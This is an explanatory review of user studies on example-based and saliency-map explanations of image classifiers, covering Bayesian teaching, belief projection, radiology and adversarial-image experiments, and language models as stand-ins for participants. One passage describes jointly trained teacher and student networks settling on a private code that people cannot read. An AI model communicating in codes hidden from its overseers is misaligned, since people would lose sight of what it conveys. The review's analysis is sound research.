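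Better evidence comes from how well people knew the categories. If workers project their own beliefs onto the network, familiar categories should help them predict its decision when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong. A dog breeder, for example, should be unusually bad at predicting that the network will confuse a Yorkshire terrier with a silky terrier. To measure familiarity, seven raters noted whether they could match the two labels in each category pair to the images. The results fit the prediction. They are given here as odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of the alternative (80% is odds of 4). According to the published coefficients, when the network was right, the odds of predicting its decision were three times as high for a pair that all seven raters knew as for a pair that none of them knew. When the network was wrong, the odds were only 0.4 times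 as high.

These data can't rule out another interpretation, that the workers had no view about how the network processes images and simply believed that such systems are usually right. They would then look for the true label and pick it, and familiarity would have the same effect. Distinguishing between the two interpretations would require photographs on which people know that their own impression is mistaken. The difference may not matter much to someone designing explanations, since in both cases the user expects too few errors.

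### Maps and examples taken apart

Because of the 15 conditions, Yang and colleagues could estimate separately what the maps and the examples contributed.

When people saw maps, their odds of predicting an error were about 1.5 times as high as without them, but their odds of predicting a correct decision were a little under 0.6 times as high. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a map can show the network attending to something silly. In the barn photograph, the map shows that the network attended more to the weathervane than to the building.

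Showing people examples made no significant difference to their predictions, whether the network was right or wrong. However, when the network was right, helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with random ones. The difference was small and not statistically significant when the network was wrong (p = 0.08).

When the network was right, people guessed its label more often if the examples had higher simulated explainee fidelity. When it was wrong, the score had no relation to people's guesses (coefficient −0.01, standard error 0.03), so it is uninformative in cases like the barn that the network calls a flagpole. Yang and colleagues conclude that incorrect judgements are harder to teach, "at least in this context". In their discussion, they go further and describe the method as well calibrated to human users, but this is true of only a third of the trials.

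A possible reason is that the examples taught people about the categories and not about the network. Suppose a worker learns from two photographs what a silky terrier looks like and still expects the network to recognise one. They will do better when the network is right and worse when it is wrong. Examples had both of these effects for unfamiliar categories. On this account, people still projected their own beliefs onto the network for these categories, but the examples had made those beliefs better informed.

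The comparison between helpful and random examples is also flawed because the two groups didn't answer quite the same questions. Each group worked through a different set of 150 trials, and the two sets together contained 167 distinct pairings of categories, so some pairings appeared in only one set. The analysis adjusts for familiarity and for the network's accuracy on each category, which should remove part of the difference.

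In a second experiment, 74 other workers saw a target image with its category and two pairs of examples, and chose the pair they thought had influenced the network more. They preferred helpful examples to misleading ones 64% of the time, but to random ones only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The preference was stronger for unfamiliar categories. People seem able to tell helpful examples from misleading ones, but barely able to tell them from random ones.

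### Suspicion or understanding

Since the explanations made people worse at predicting the network's correct decisions, they may mainly have made people suspicious of it. Bayes' rule offers a rough way to check this. If people learned only that the network makes mistakes more often than they had thought, they should multiply the odds of an error by the same factor for every photograph, but if they learned to spot the photographs the network tends to get wrong, they should raise the odds only for those.

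Participants who pick the untrue label on a trial are in effect predicting that the network will make an error. The published rates imply that the full explanation multiplied the odds of this prediction by 1.63 when the network was wrong and by 1.55 when it was right. For the maps, the published coefficients give 1.54 and 1.75, respectively. This looks far more like general suspicion than knowledge of where the network fails, though averages over many people and photographs can't settle the matter.

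Workers predicted 44.0% of the model's errors when they saw up to five photographs and their maps, up from 32.5% when they saw one photograph. More random guessing probably doesn't explain the increase. That much guessing would have lowered the share of the model's correct decisions that workers predicted to about 62%, but that share fell only to 78.9%.

General suspicion still has some value. The maps weakened the link between familiarity and prediction, so people were more willing to doubt the network on photographs of things they knew well. Yang and colleagues consider this their best evidence that explanations counteract belief projection, and it is good evidence. A user who stops assuming that the network shares their view has learned something true about it. But telling people how often the network is wrong might teach the same lesson, and none of the 15 conditions did that.

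### What the mix of trials hides

The network was wrong in two thirds of the study's cases, and few people would use a classifier with that error rate. The researchers needed many errors to study how people foresee them, but this choice also determines the main result. In the published rates, the full explanation lowers fidelity by 6.36 percentage points when the network is right and raises it by 11.44 when the network is wrong. It therefore raises total fidelity only if the network is right in less than 11.44 / (11.44 + 6.36), or about 64%, of cases.

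| Share of decisions that are correct | Fidelity without explanation | Fidelity with full explanation | Always predicting the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in the study) | 50.1% | 55.6% | 33% |
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% | 50% |
| 64% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 64% |
| 80% | 74.7% | 71.9% | 80% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 75.4% | 90% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and even the first row comes out slightly above the totals that Yang and colleagues report. They hold only if people would predict the same share of the network's errors, and the same share of its correct decisions, however often it errs. That is doubtful, because people who are told whether their guesses were right would presumably grow less suspicious of a network that is nearly always right. The photographs also weren't typical, because the researchers drew half of the categories from those that are easiest or hardest for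 the network, and the other half from categories that it confuses with these.

With that caution, the last column is the most sobering. If a network is right 90% of the time, someone who recognises the photographs and ignores the explanation can use belief projection to predict its answers 90% of the time, well above what either group would reach.

Total fidelity may be the wrong measure, though. If a network gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, then at the published rates users would foresee 44 of the 100 errors with explanations and 33 without them. They would also wrongly expect an error on 190 of the correct decisions with explanations, compared with 133 without. That is about five extra false alarms for each extra error caught. The explanations are well worth having if a false alarm means a second look at an X-ray and a missed error sends a patient home with a collapsed lung, but not if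 the network sorts holiday photographs.

### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

The X-ray case comes from *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which applied Bayesian teaching to AlbuNet, a network that detects pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The participants were seven radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) and one medical student.

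Each explanation contained four X-rays from the training data: one in which the AI correctly found a pneumothorax, one in which it correctly found none, one false alarm and one miss. The explainee model had the same architecture as the target model, but the researchers fitted its final decision thresholds to just these four images. They sampled 10,000 such sets and kept those that led the explainee model to predict the AI's decision with near certainty.

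In each trial of the prediction block, the participant first diagnosed the target X-ray on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then went through the four examples, each with its saliency map, the true diagnosis and the AI's diagnosis. Finally, the participant saw the target X-ray again with the AI's map, predicted the AI's diagnosis and learned whether the prediction was right. The AI was wrong on four of the eight trials. Participants correctly predicted six of the AI's eight diagnoses on average, and every participant got between five and seven right.

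Six out of eight is better than belief projection would give. A doctor who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and expected the AI to agree would score four. A statistical model also predicted the participants' answers better when it included the AI's decision as well as their own diagnosis, so they weren't answering only from their own diagnosis. Folke and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked.

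The block had no condition without explanations, so the six conditions have no baseline. The maps are also a problem. AlbuNet gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a pneumothorax, and the AI makes its diagnosis from how many pixels have a high probability. The saliency map showed these probabilities, from black for 0 to white for 1, so a participant who saw a large white patch on the target X-ray could more or less tell what the AI had decided without looking at any examples. Participants may also have improved because of the feedback, which the ImageNet workers did not get.

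The other two blocks, also of eight trials each, measured trust. Participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. One block included both maps and examples, while the other included only maps. Participants certified the AI in 46 of 64 cases (72%) when its diagnosis was correct and in 25 of 64 (39%) when it was wrong. Folke and colleagues call this pattern appropriate trust. Adding examples made no reliable difference, and this was the study's only comparison that isolated the effect of the examples chosen by Bayesian teaching.

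Appropriate trust may have a simple explanation. A competent doctor who certifies the AI whenever it agrees with their own diagnosis will certify it more often when it is right. Agreement seems to have driven the participants' decisions. In 16 of the 25 cases in which participants certified a wrong diagnosis, they gave agreement with the AI as a reason, so they had probably made the same mistake. The researchers explicitly asked six participants about agreement, and those six certified a diagnosis they disagreed with in only three cases altogether.

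A few of the written comments are more encouraging than the quantitative results. Some participants refused to certify the AI on a case it had got right because they had noticed that it did badly on that type of case, such as lungs with earlier surgery. A hospital would want its staff to have this kind of general knowledge. The study can't show how often explanations produce such knowledge, and Folke and colleagues list the small sample and the single disease as its main limitations.

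### Photographs that fool the network

A user most needs an explanation when the network is confidently wrong about something that looks obvious. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, using unaltered photographs that people find easy to identify but classifiers get badly wrong. For example, the network labeled one accordion a "breastplate".

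The researchers chose 30 categories and picked three photographs for each, one that the network classified correctly and two that it got wrong, of which one was ordinary and one adversarial. This time the examples explained ResNet-50 itself, not a hybrid. Only the explainee model had a new last layer, a probabilistic one that chose between two labels. For each trial, the researchers used the first of up to 200 candidate sets of examples that brought the explainee model above 0.8. They found no set that scored high enough for one ordinary error, which left 89 trials. The 160 participants were split into four groups of 40, which saw no explanation, only maps, only examples, or both.

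Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression. Converted into probabilities for a typical participant and category, they come to this:

| Share of decisions foreseen | Adversarial errors | Ordinary errors | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Maps only | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples only | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Maps and examples | 47% | 39% | 88% |

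Belief projection is even clearer here than in the ImageNet study. Without explanations, people predicted nearly all of the model's correct decisions but only about a quarter of its errors. Maps helped a lot with both kinds of error, with little loss of accuracy on correct decisions. The paper's text puts the benefit of maps on adversarial images at about four times that of examples, but its coefficients (1.01 and 0.46) put it at a little over twice.

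Examples were less helpful than maps for predicting the network's errors and more harmful for predicting its correct decisions. People who saw both did no better than people who saw only maps. All the examples had passed the Bayesian teaching threshold, so poor selection by the method's own standard doesn't explain these results. The ImageNet study had already found that examples lowered fidelity for familiar categories when the network was right. The categories in this study must also have been familiar, because the control group predicted 97% of the network's correct decisions.

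Applying the earlier check for suspicion to these data shows that maps roughly doubled the odds that a participant expected an error on ordinary photographs, whether the network was right or wrong. On adversarial photographs, maps multiplied those odds by 2.7. There they seem to have given people information about the particular photograph, presumably because the network was attending to something strange, as Folke and colleagues suggest. Examples showed the opposite pattern, multiplying the odds by 1.6 on adversarial errors and by 4.7 on correct decisions, so they made people doubt the network mostly when it was right.

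The mix of trials matters again, since only 30 of the 89 decisions were correct. Excluding the adversarial photographs, and using the same arithmetic as before, the break-even point is about 86% correct decisions for maps alone and about 55% for maps with examples. Someone who had to choose an explanation based on this experiment would show the map without the examples.

### The record of other user studies

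Other laboratories have also found both the gain on errors and the loss on correct decisions. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, including the ImageNet and adversarial ones. Of the 47 that had a baseline without explanations, 55% reported a benefit on some measure, 70% reported no effect on some measure, and 30% reported a harm. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Müller warns against reading much into these percentages, which count weak and strong effects equally. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

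The maps helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, mostly when the AI was wrong. No study that asked people to predict the AI's output found a benefit in every condition. When people classified the image themselves, the few benefits came when the AI was right.

Müller attributes much of this to the fact that a map shows only which parts of an image the network used. If a network relies on a caption or a background, people can see that from the map. If it confuses two species of fox, the map doesn't help, because it highlights the fox whichever species the network predicts. This is consistent with the stronger effect on adversarial photographs. In every study that added information about what the network had recognised in the highlighted region, such as similar training images, the combination did better than maps alone. The adversarial study found no such advantage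 for Bayesian teaching, even though it also combines maps with examples, perhaps because the examples illustrated the two labels and not the region that had misled the network.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an effect close in size to that of the ImageNet study. The researchers asked 64 people whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph, and paid a bonus for each right answer. Everyone saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these photographs. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time. People without them were right 55.1% of the time, only about five points better than chance, despite the examples and the bonus.

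In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, 11 participants described examples as an easy and fast way to compare cases. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates each action of a simulated racing car with typical scenes. For acceleration, participants rated scenes chosen by a program about as highly as scenes chosen by people, and for the other actions they rated the program's scenes slightly lower. Müller notes that people often like explanations that don't improve their performance, so such ratings are weak evidence of understanding. High ratings may even be a warning sign. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that user studies have found examples persuasive, and that examples often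 made people rely more on an AI's predictions even when these were wrong.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, show how the choice of examples can reduce this danger. In their study, 98 English speakers judged a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. They saw each digit with three training examples of the class that the network had chosen, and rated from 1 to 5 how correct the network's answer was. Half of the 36 answers were wrong. One group saw the examples that the network represented as most similar to the digit. The other saw examples typical of the class in the features that matter most for recognising it.

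Typical examples made the errors easier to spot. Participants who saw them gave wrong answers an average rating of 2.49, against 2.83 in the other group, while correct answers got practically the same rating in both (4.33 and 4.35). The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether either kind is better than none. But unlike in the ImageNet study, well-chosen examples helped people spot the network's errors without making them worse at recognizing its correct answers.

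The contrast makes sense because the methods have different goals. When the network mislabels a barn as a flagpole, good examples by the ImageNet study's standard are the flagpoles that make the barn look most like a flagpole. Those suit someone who has to guess the label, but someone who already knows the label and has to decide whether to trust it needs ordinary flagpoles, which make the barn look out of place. Bayesian teaching could accommodate this by selecting examples to teach that the network is wrong in this case, but none of the three studies of the method tried it.

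The ImageNet and adversarial studies also gave participants no chance to learn from their mistakes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a design that would suit Bayesian teaching better. Participants make 20 predictions with feedback on the AI's actual answer, then 20 more without feedback. The second set measures what they have learned about the AI, which is closer to a regular user's knowledge than a first impression is.

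Experiments like these are slow and expensive, and the effects are small. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for the participants. They ran 14 models through adapted versions of five human studies to see whether the models would rank the explanations as people had. A stand-in's estimates of how well people do can be wrong and still give the right ranking, as long as they are off by a similar amount for each explanation. The smaller the human difference, the less these errors can vary without changing the ranking. In one of the five studies, healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier. The human differences were small, and only 5 of the 14 models reliably reproduced the human ranking. Kenny and colleagues present the stand-ins as a complement to user testing, not a replacement. When the difference is about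 five percentage points, as in the ImageNet study, there is a real risk that a stand-in would pick the wrong explanation.

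## Modelling the person who receives the explanation

A program that models the user incorrectly can select the worst examples for that user. In the one-dimensional example with the barn and the weathervane, the program placed the target photograph at 1, on the tall and thin side. Set A then had a simulated explainee fidelity of 0.82 and set C had 0.18. A user who looks at the building instead of the weathervane might see something squat and place the photograph at −1. For this user, set A has a fidelity of 0.18 and set C has 0.82. A program that always shows the set it scored highest would still show A, and the user would become more confident that the network had answered "barn".

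### The target model as its own student

In the ImageNet study, the explainee model used the target model's own features. This is convenient because the features are available for any photograph and require no data from people. The explainee model's scores tracked people's guesses only when the target model was right.

The squat barn example suggests why. If a network labels a barn "flagpole", its features probably place the photograph near photographs of flagpoles. An explainee model with the same features will readily accept "flagpole" too, whereas a person may see only a barn. Such a model therefore resembles a person least when the network is wrong.

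A more realistic prior would not fix this. Lowering the starting probability of "flagpole" from one half to one third would reduce set A's fidelity from 0.82 to 0.69. But changing the prior multiplies the odds for every set of examples by the same factor, so it never changes which set ranks first. To choose better examples for a given photograph, the program needs a better model of how people respond to examples.

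In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions of the 2021 explainee model correlated only weakly with human answers. They add that although the 2021 paper argued that people think about an AI as they think about other agents, its explainee model did not include this idea. They also object in general to using neural networks as explainee models, because a network that imitates users is another black box. It therefore gives a designer little idea of how to improve an explanation, and nobody knows how it will behave in a new setting.

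### Comparing the map with one's own drawing

Their replacement covers only saliency maps. It assumes that people start from belief projection. They compare the map they see with the one they would have drawn to justify each label. For example, the more the map resembles the one they would have drawn for "flagpole", the more they expect the AI to have answered "flagpole".

Write x for the photograph, e for the AI's map and c for a label. The probability that a person expects label c after seeing the map is

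P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The sum runs over the labels on offer, of which there were two in the experiment. Yang and colleagues measured the prior P(c | x) by asking a group of people who saw no map, and used the share who chose c. The likelihood is

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ (1 − sim))

where sim is the cosine similarity between the AI's map and h, the average of the maps that people drew for label c:

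sim = Σ eᵢ hᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ hᵢ²)

These sums run over pixels. The similarity is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The exponential comes from work by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. The only free parameter, λ (lambda), sets how steeply it falls.

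With two labels, the λ in front cancels and Bayes' rule reduces to

posterior odds = prior odds × exp(λ (sim₁ − sim₂))

Suppose the barn photograph has three regions, the weathervane, the roof and the walls, and the AI's map gives them the values 1, 0.5 and 0. People mark only the weathervane (1, 0, 0) when they draw a map for "flagpole", and the roof and walls (0, 1, 1) when they draw one for "barn". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.89 to the flagpole drawing and 0.32 to the barn drawing. A third of people expected "flagpole" without a map, so the prior odds are 0.5. With λ = 2, the map multiplies these odds by e^(2 × 0.58), or 3.2, which raises the probability of "flagpole" from 0.33 to 0.61. With λ = 5, the probability would reach 0.90.

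The formula also predicts that a map won't help people choose between two classes if they would mark the same evidence for both. People asked to mark the evidence for "silky terrier" and for "Yorkshire terrier" in one photograph would presumably circle the same dog both times, so the two similarities would be equal and the map would leave the odds unchanged. This fits Müller's observation that maps don't help when a network confuses two species of fox.

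To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used the 89 trials of the adversarial study. One group of 41 people guessed the AI's label without a map, and another group of 46 guessed it with one. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew maps for the true label and for the alternative. The published coefficients give these averages:

| Share of decisions foreseen | No map, measured | With map, measured | With map, theory |
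|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| AI right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The theory reproduces both the gain on errors and the small loss on correct decisions, although its formula contains no information about whether the AI was right. Across the 89 photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured fidelity was .86. (Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.)

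That correlation makes the theory look better than it is. The prior is a measurement of how people respond to these photographs, so even a theory that ignored the maps would predict much of the pattern. A regression that uses only whether the AI was right and whether people saw a map accounts for 65% of the variation in fidelity.

Comparing the full model with reduced versions is a better test. For each photograph, Yang and colleagues fitted λ on the other 88 and measured the squared error of the prediction. Ignoring the map and using only the prior raised the average error by 0.014. Replacing cosine similarity with a sum of pixel-by-pixel differences raised it by 0.005. Replacing the exponential with a symmetrical curve, which can't fall steadily as maps become less similar, raised it by 0.015. All three increases were statistically significant. People's responses therefore depend on the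 particular map, roughly as the theory predicts. The evidence for cosine similarity is weaker, since the pixel-by-pixel version still achieves nearly two thirds of the full model's improvement over the prior.

The main practical drawback is that every new photograph needs a fresh set of drawings for each label, plus a group of people to supply the prior. The two drawing groups made about 12,000 drawings for 89 photographs. Yang and colleagues also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the true label, because their drawings were too far from the average. The researchers took such deviations as a sign of inattention, which is plausible, but the procedure also removes anyone who sees a photograph differently. The researchers concede that the need for drawings limits the theory's use and suggest that programs might one day approximate the drawings.

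Using the theory to select maps would also create a new problem, because a program that searched freely for the most convincing map would arrive at a rationalisation, with high fidelity and no faithfulness. In the barn example, the map that most favours "flagpole" is people's own flagpole drawing, which would raise the probability of "flagpole" to 0.79 whatever the network had responded to. It would be safer to use the theory to filter maps that already describe the network. A designer could then try to catch maps that lower fidelity, as 33 of the 89 did in the experiment, before a user sees them. Yang and colleagues tested whether the theory predicts people's answers, but they didn't use it to choose what people saw.

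### Learners who prefer simple rules

Drawings are useful only for networks that process images. The University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* relies on a more general assumption, that people prefer simple rules to complicated ones. The project, run jointly with the Valencian Research Institute for AI and the companies Equinor and Eviny, focuses on explaining AI systems through simple examples. It aims to develop mathematical measures of simplicity that agree with what people find simple.

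A proof-of-concept thesis with the same title, *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI*, sets out to explain a network that recognises a logical rule about which letters appear in an image. Suppose the network answers "yes" only if an image contains both A and B, and the learner adopts the shortest rule that fits the examples. If a teacher shows only an image with both letters ("yes") and one with just an A ("no"), the learner will wrongly conclude that the network looks only for a B. A third image, with just a B ("no"), rules out this and every other rule shorter than the right one. These three examples are enough, and the program can find them knowing only which rules the learner considers short.

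People may not share that ordering. In one of the project's experiments, the letters also varied in size and rotation, which had nothing to do with the rule. A person who thinks size might matter has many more short rules to eliminate than the program accounts for. The researchers therefore tested people who knew in advance which features were relevant. These people identified the rules more successfully from the selected examples than from random ones.

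The theory behind the project gives some reason to teach by example. In *The Teaching Size*, Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019) measured how much information it takes to teach a program to a learner who prefers simple programs. The examples were usually smaller than the program they identified. But one concept can have many equivalent representations, a problem that Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) study in *When Redundancy Matters*. "Both letters are present" and "it is false that at least one letter is missing" describe the same images, but the first is much easier to apply. A learner could therefore identify the right concept but represent it in a form that is awkward to use.

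People seem to favour simplicity when they teach. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to make necklaces that would teach someone else the patterns needed to make new ones. The necklaces were simpler than expected, judged by the length of the shortest description that could generate each one. This supports showing simple examples, but it doesn't establish that learners search for the shortest rule.

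The bigger doubt is whether the network has a short rule to convey. A network that has learned a rule about two letters does, but there may be no short rule that covers everything ResNet-50 calls a flagpole. A learner who prefers short rules would still find one, such as "anything tall and thin", and apply it where it fails. The simplicity assumption therefore suits classifiers whose behaviour a short rule can at least approximate, and a designer would have to check that this is the case before using the assumption. The University of Bergen's *Papers* page shows that the project has since turned to time-series classifiers, and several of its papers on them concern simplified versions of the data.

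### Training a student network

A researcher could train a model of the learner instead of describing one by hand. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained pairs of networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a concept and produces examples, and the student guesses the concept from them.

The usual method trains the teacher and student networks together to reduce the student's errors. This works well for the student, but the pair can end up using a private code. In Milli and colleagues' example, the teacher might show a giraffe to convey "dog" and a hippo to convey "Siamese cat". The training doesn't discourage this as long as the student decodes the pictures correctly. Researchers in machine teaching call such arrangements coding tricks and have proposed formal conditions to exclude them.

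Milli and colleagues instead trained the student first, on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. When the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points inside it, the student learned to guess rectangles that contained all the points it had received. The teacher could then gain nothing from points outside the rectangle, and it learned to give two opposite corners, as human teachers do in this game.

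In another task, each concept was a property or a combination of properties, such as "red" or "red circle". The sensible strategy is to show two objects that share only the required properties, such as a large red square and a small red circle for "red". The teacher that trained second did this 87% of the time. Random examples did so 36% of the time, and the jointly trained teacher's examples never did. With categories of animals, the sensible strategy is to choose two different kinds of animal, so that the student doesn't settle on too narrow a category. The teacher that trained second always did this, while joint training produced such examples 20% of the time at best.

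One round of training the student and then the teacher was enough, as further rounds didn't make the examples more intuitive. Joint training also didn't produce more intuitive examples when it started from a student that had already learned from random examples, so the important factor seems to be that the student stays fixed while the teacher learns.

The experiments on people were less impressive. In one, 60 people saw two lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same concept. Those who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts entirely right, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples. In the task with combined properties, 80 people classified new images, scoring 76% with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones. No one in either experiment saw examples from a jointly trained teacher, so the claim that people can't read such examples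 rests on how little the examples resemble the sensible strategies, although resemblance scores like 0% make the claim hard to doubt.

Milli and colleagues think that people did worse than the student network partly because they started with different expectations. In the line task, each concept consisted of two separate clusters of lengths, but many people seem to have assumed that it also included everything between the two examples. In the other task, they gave too much weight to colour. Two-stage training had prevented the teacher and student networks from developing a private code, but the student was still a poor model of human learners.

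The target and explainee models in the ImageNet study weren't trained to communicate, so they had no private code of this kind. But because they used the same features, examples could succeed in the simulation through similarities that no person would notice.

### The examples people choose

People's expectations also show in the examples they pick for others. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to teach someone to recognise invented creatures. Each category was a series of gradual blends from one creature to a quite different one. When participants could show only one member, they most often chose the midpoint (26% of choices, compared with 12.5% for each end). With two, they most often chose both ends, and with three, both ends and the middle.

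Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with four selection rules, which they applied to the features of two image networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The first rule picks the most typical members of the category. The second picks members that are as different from each other as possible. The third, joint representativeness, picks a set of examples so that every member of the category is close to at least one of them. The fourth adds the scores for difference and representativeness. The table gives each rule's average error, which combines the examples' distance from the midpoint with their distance from each other.

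| Selection rule | Two examples, ResNet | Two examples, ViT | Three examples, ResNet | Three examples, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 0.439 | 0.425 | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Most different | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Jointly representative | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Representative and different | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.040 |

Picking the most typical members fails badly because they are all near the midpoint and nearly identical. Picking the most different ones has the subtler flaw that it does little to favour a third example in the middle. On a straight scale from 0 to 1, the three pairwise distances between the two ends and a third example add up to 2 wherever the third one is. With ResNet's features, the rule put the third example at 0.11, very close to the first.

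ViT's features matched people better than ResNet's in most comparisons, though not when the rule chose two jointly representative examples. An explainee model need not share the target model's features, and one that uses ViT's features might be closer to a person even when the target is ResNet-50. This is a guess based on data from 24 students and three families of imaginary animals, but testing it would take little effort.

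The results also suggest why people might mistake selected examples for a fair picture of a category. Someone who would choose examples that show its whole range may assume that others do the same. But Qiu and colleagues studied how people choose examples, not what they infer from examples chosen by others.

The single-example choices were split between the middle and the ends, so one explainee model may not suit everyone. *I-CEE* (2023) tailors examples to what a particular user already knows. It compares this method with Bayesian teaching on photographs of birds and traffic signs. Participants first studied two of the four classes, so that they would think like the simulated user for whom the program had chosen the examples. This training helped control the experiment, but a hospital or a bank would have to find out what each person knows and adjust the model to match.

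### Language models as participants

A language model needs no drawings, can read text and tables as well as images, and is trained on a vast amount of human writing. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 such models as stand-ins for people. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model and people rank the explanations identically and −1 if the orders are reversed. In the loan study, where people had rated many individual plans, they instead checked whether the models' willingness ratings were lower for plans that required larger changes, as people's had been.

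| Human study | Average rank correlation | Models with exactly the human order | Models with a 95% interval entirely above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a decision rule | 0.71 | 8 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Using AI advice to predict incomes | 0.67 | 4 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Interest in a recommended film | 0.76 | none | 13 of 14 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | 0.57 | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Acting on advice after a refused loan | 0.51 | not applicable | 14 of 14 |

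In the three studies that compared only three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 from a single model is weak evidence, because half of the six possible orders correlate at least that well with the human order. If all 14 models had ranked the conditions at random, two or three would have matched the human order exactly, so eight matches is a good result, but four is not much better than chance.

The study of learning a decision rule is closest to Bayesian teaching. People learned to make predictions about blood alcohol content and then answered new questions without help. They got 63.6% right after counterfactual explanations (which show a change that would have altered the outcome), 61.4% after causal explanations, and 59.0% after no explanation. Eight models reproduced this order and five swapped two neighbouring conditions. Only Gemma 3 27B had a negative correlation.

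But the models did a different task. The formula for blood alcohol is widely known, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about five variables with names like X1 and X2. This prevents a model from reciting the formula, but it also removes people's prior beliefs about drinking from the task. A good explainee model has to get such beliefs right, because explanations most need to overcome belief projection. The agreement is therefore some evidence about which kinds of explanation help learners in general, but little evidence about whether a language model shares people's preconceptions.

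Some failures came from models that were too capable. In one task, which Kenny and colleagues left out of the main results, models inferred people's professions from their biographies. They did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. A participant who already knows the answer can't show how much an explanation would help someone who doesn't, and this problem will probably grow as models improve. But in the diabetes study, two recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, had correlations of −0.5 with the human order. Kenny and colleagues found that 21% of a sample of responses from all 14 models in that study contradicted the numbers or rules the model had received. However, these errors were about as common in successful attempts as in unsuccessful ones, so they don't explain the poor rankings.

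The models agreed with people more often when people's responses differed more between conditions. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the size of that difference had a correlation of .54 with the share of models that ordered the pair as people did. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses were usually enough to make a model's ranking stable, but more samples can't make up for a small human difference, because a stable ranking can still differ from the human one.

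Their argument for trusting the rankings also assumes that the explanations are of clearly different types, such as counterfactuals and no explanation. A language model is therefore useful for deciding which two or three types of explanation to test with people. Bayesian teaching needs the model to compare many sets of four photographs, which is harder because the sets are all the same type of explanation. To test whether it can, researchers would need people's answers to individual sets, like those the ImageNet study collected, because averages for each type of explanation don't show which photographs worked.

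## The cost of example selection on larger models and tasks

Bayesian teaching compares sets of examples, which takes computing time, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. Applying it to larger models is also difficult for other reasons. In the ImageNet study, four photographs explained a single decision, so explaining a whole network would take a great many sets. The researchers also had a short list of possible labels, an open collection of training photographs and a formula for what the explainee would conclude. People who want to explain a language model often have none of these.

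### Searching for a good set

With 1,000 photographs in a category, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 ways to choose two. Choosing two from each of two categories gives 499,500² sets, which is where the figure of about 10¹¹ in the ImageNet study comes from. The last column below gives the time needed to score every set at a billion sets per second.

| Examples per category | Choices within one category | Complete sets | Time to score them all |
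|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 320 days |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 billion years |

Yang and colleagues avoided this by drawing 1,000 random pairs from each category and combining every pair from one category with every pair from the other to get their million sets. These sets usually covered the whole range of fidelity from 0 to 1, which was all the experiment required.

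The size of the pool matters less than it appears to from the table, because a random search only has to find a good set, not the best one. If the search draws 1,000 random pairs from a category, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the category's best 0.3%, whether the category contains half a million pairs or several trillion.

The scoring formula reduces the computation further, because simulated explainee fidelity depends only on how well the target image fits each of the two pairs. A program can therefore score the pairs separately, so two thousand fits are enough for a million sets. The best of all 2.5 × 10¹¹ sets combines the flagpole pair that fits the target best with the barn pair that fits it worst, and a program can find both by scoring 999,000 pairs. This set would have the same flaw as set D in the one-dimensional example, since its barns would be as unlike the target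 as possible. Even with five examples per category, the same method would take under five hours at a billion fits per second. The method fails if the explainee model has to judge the examples together, as a person presumably does.

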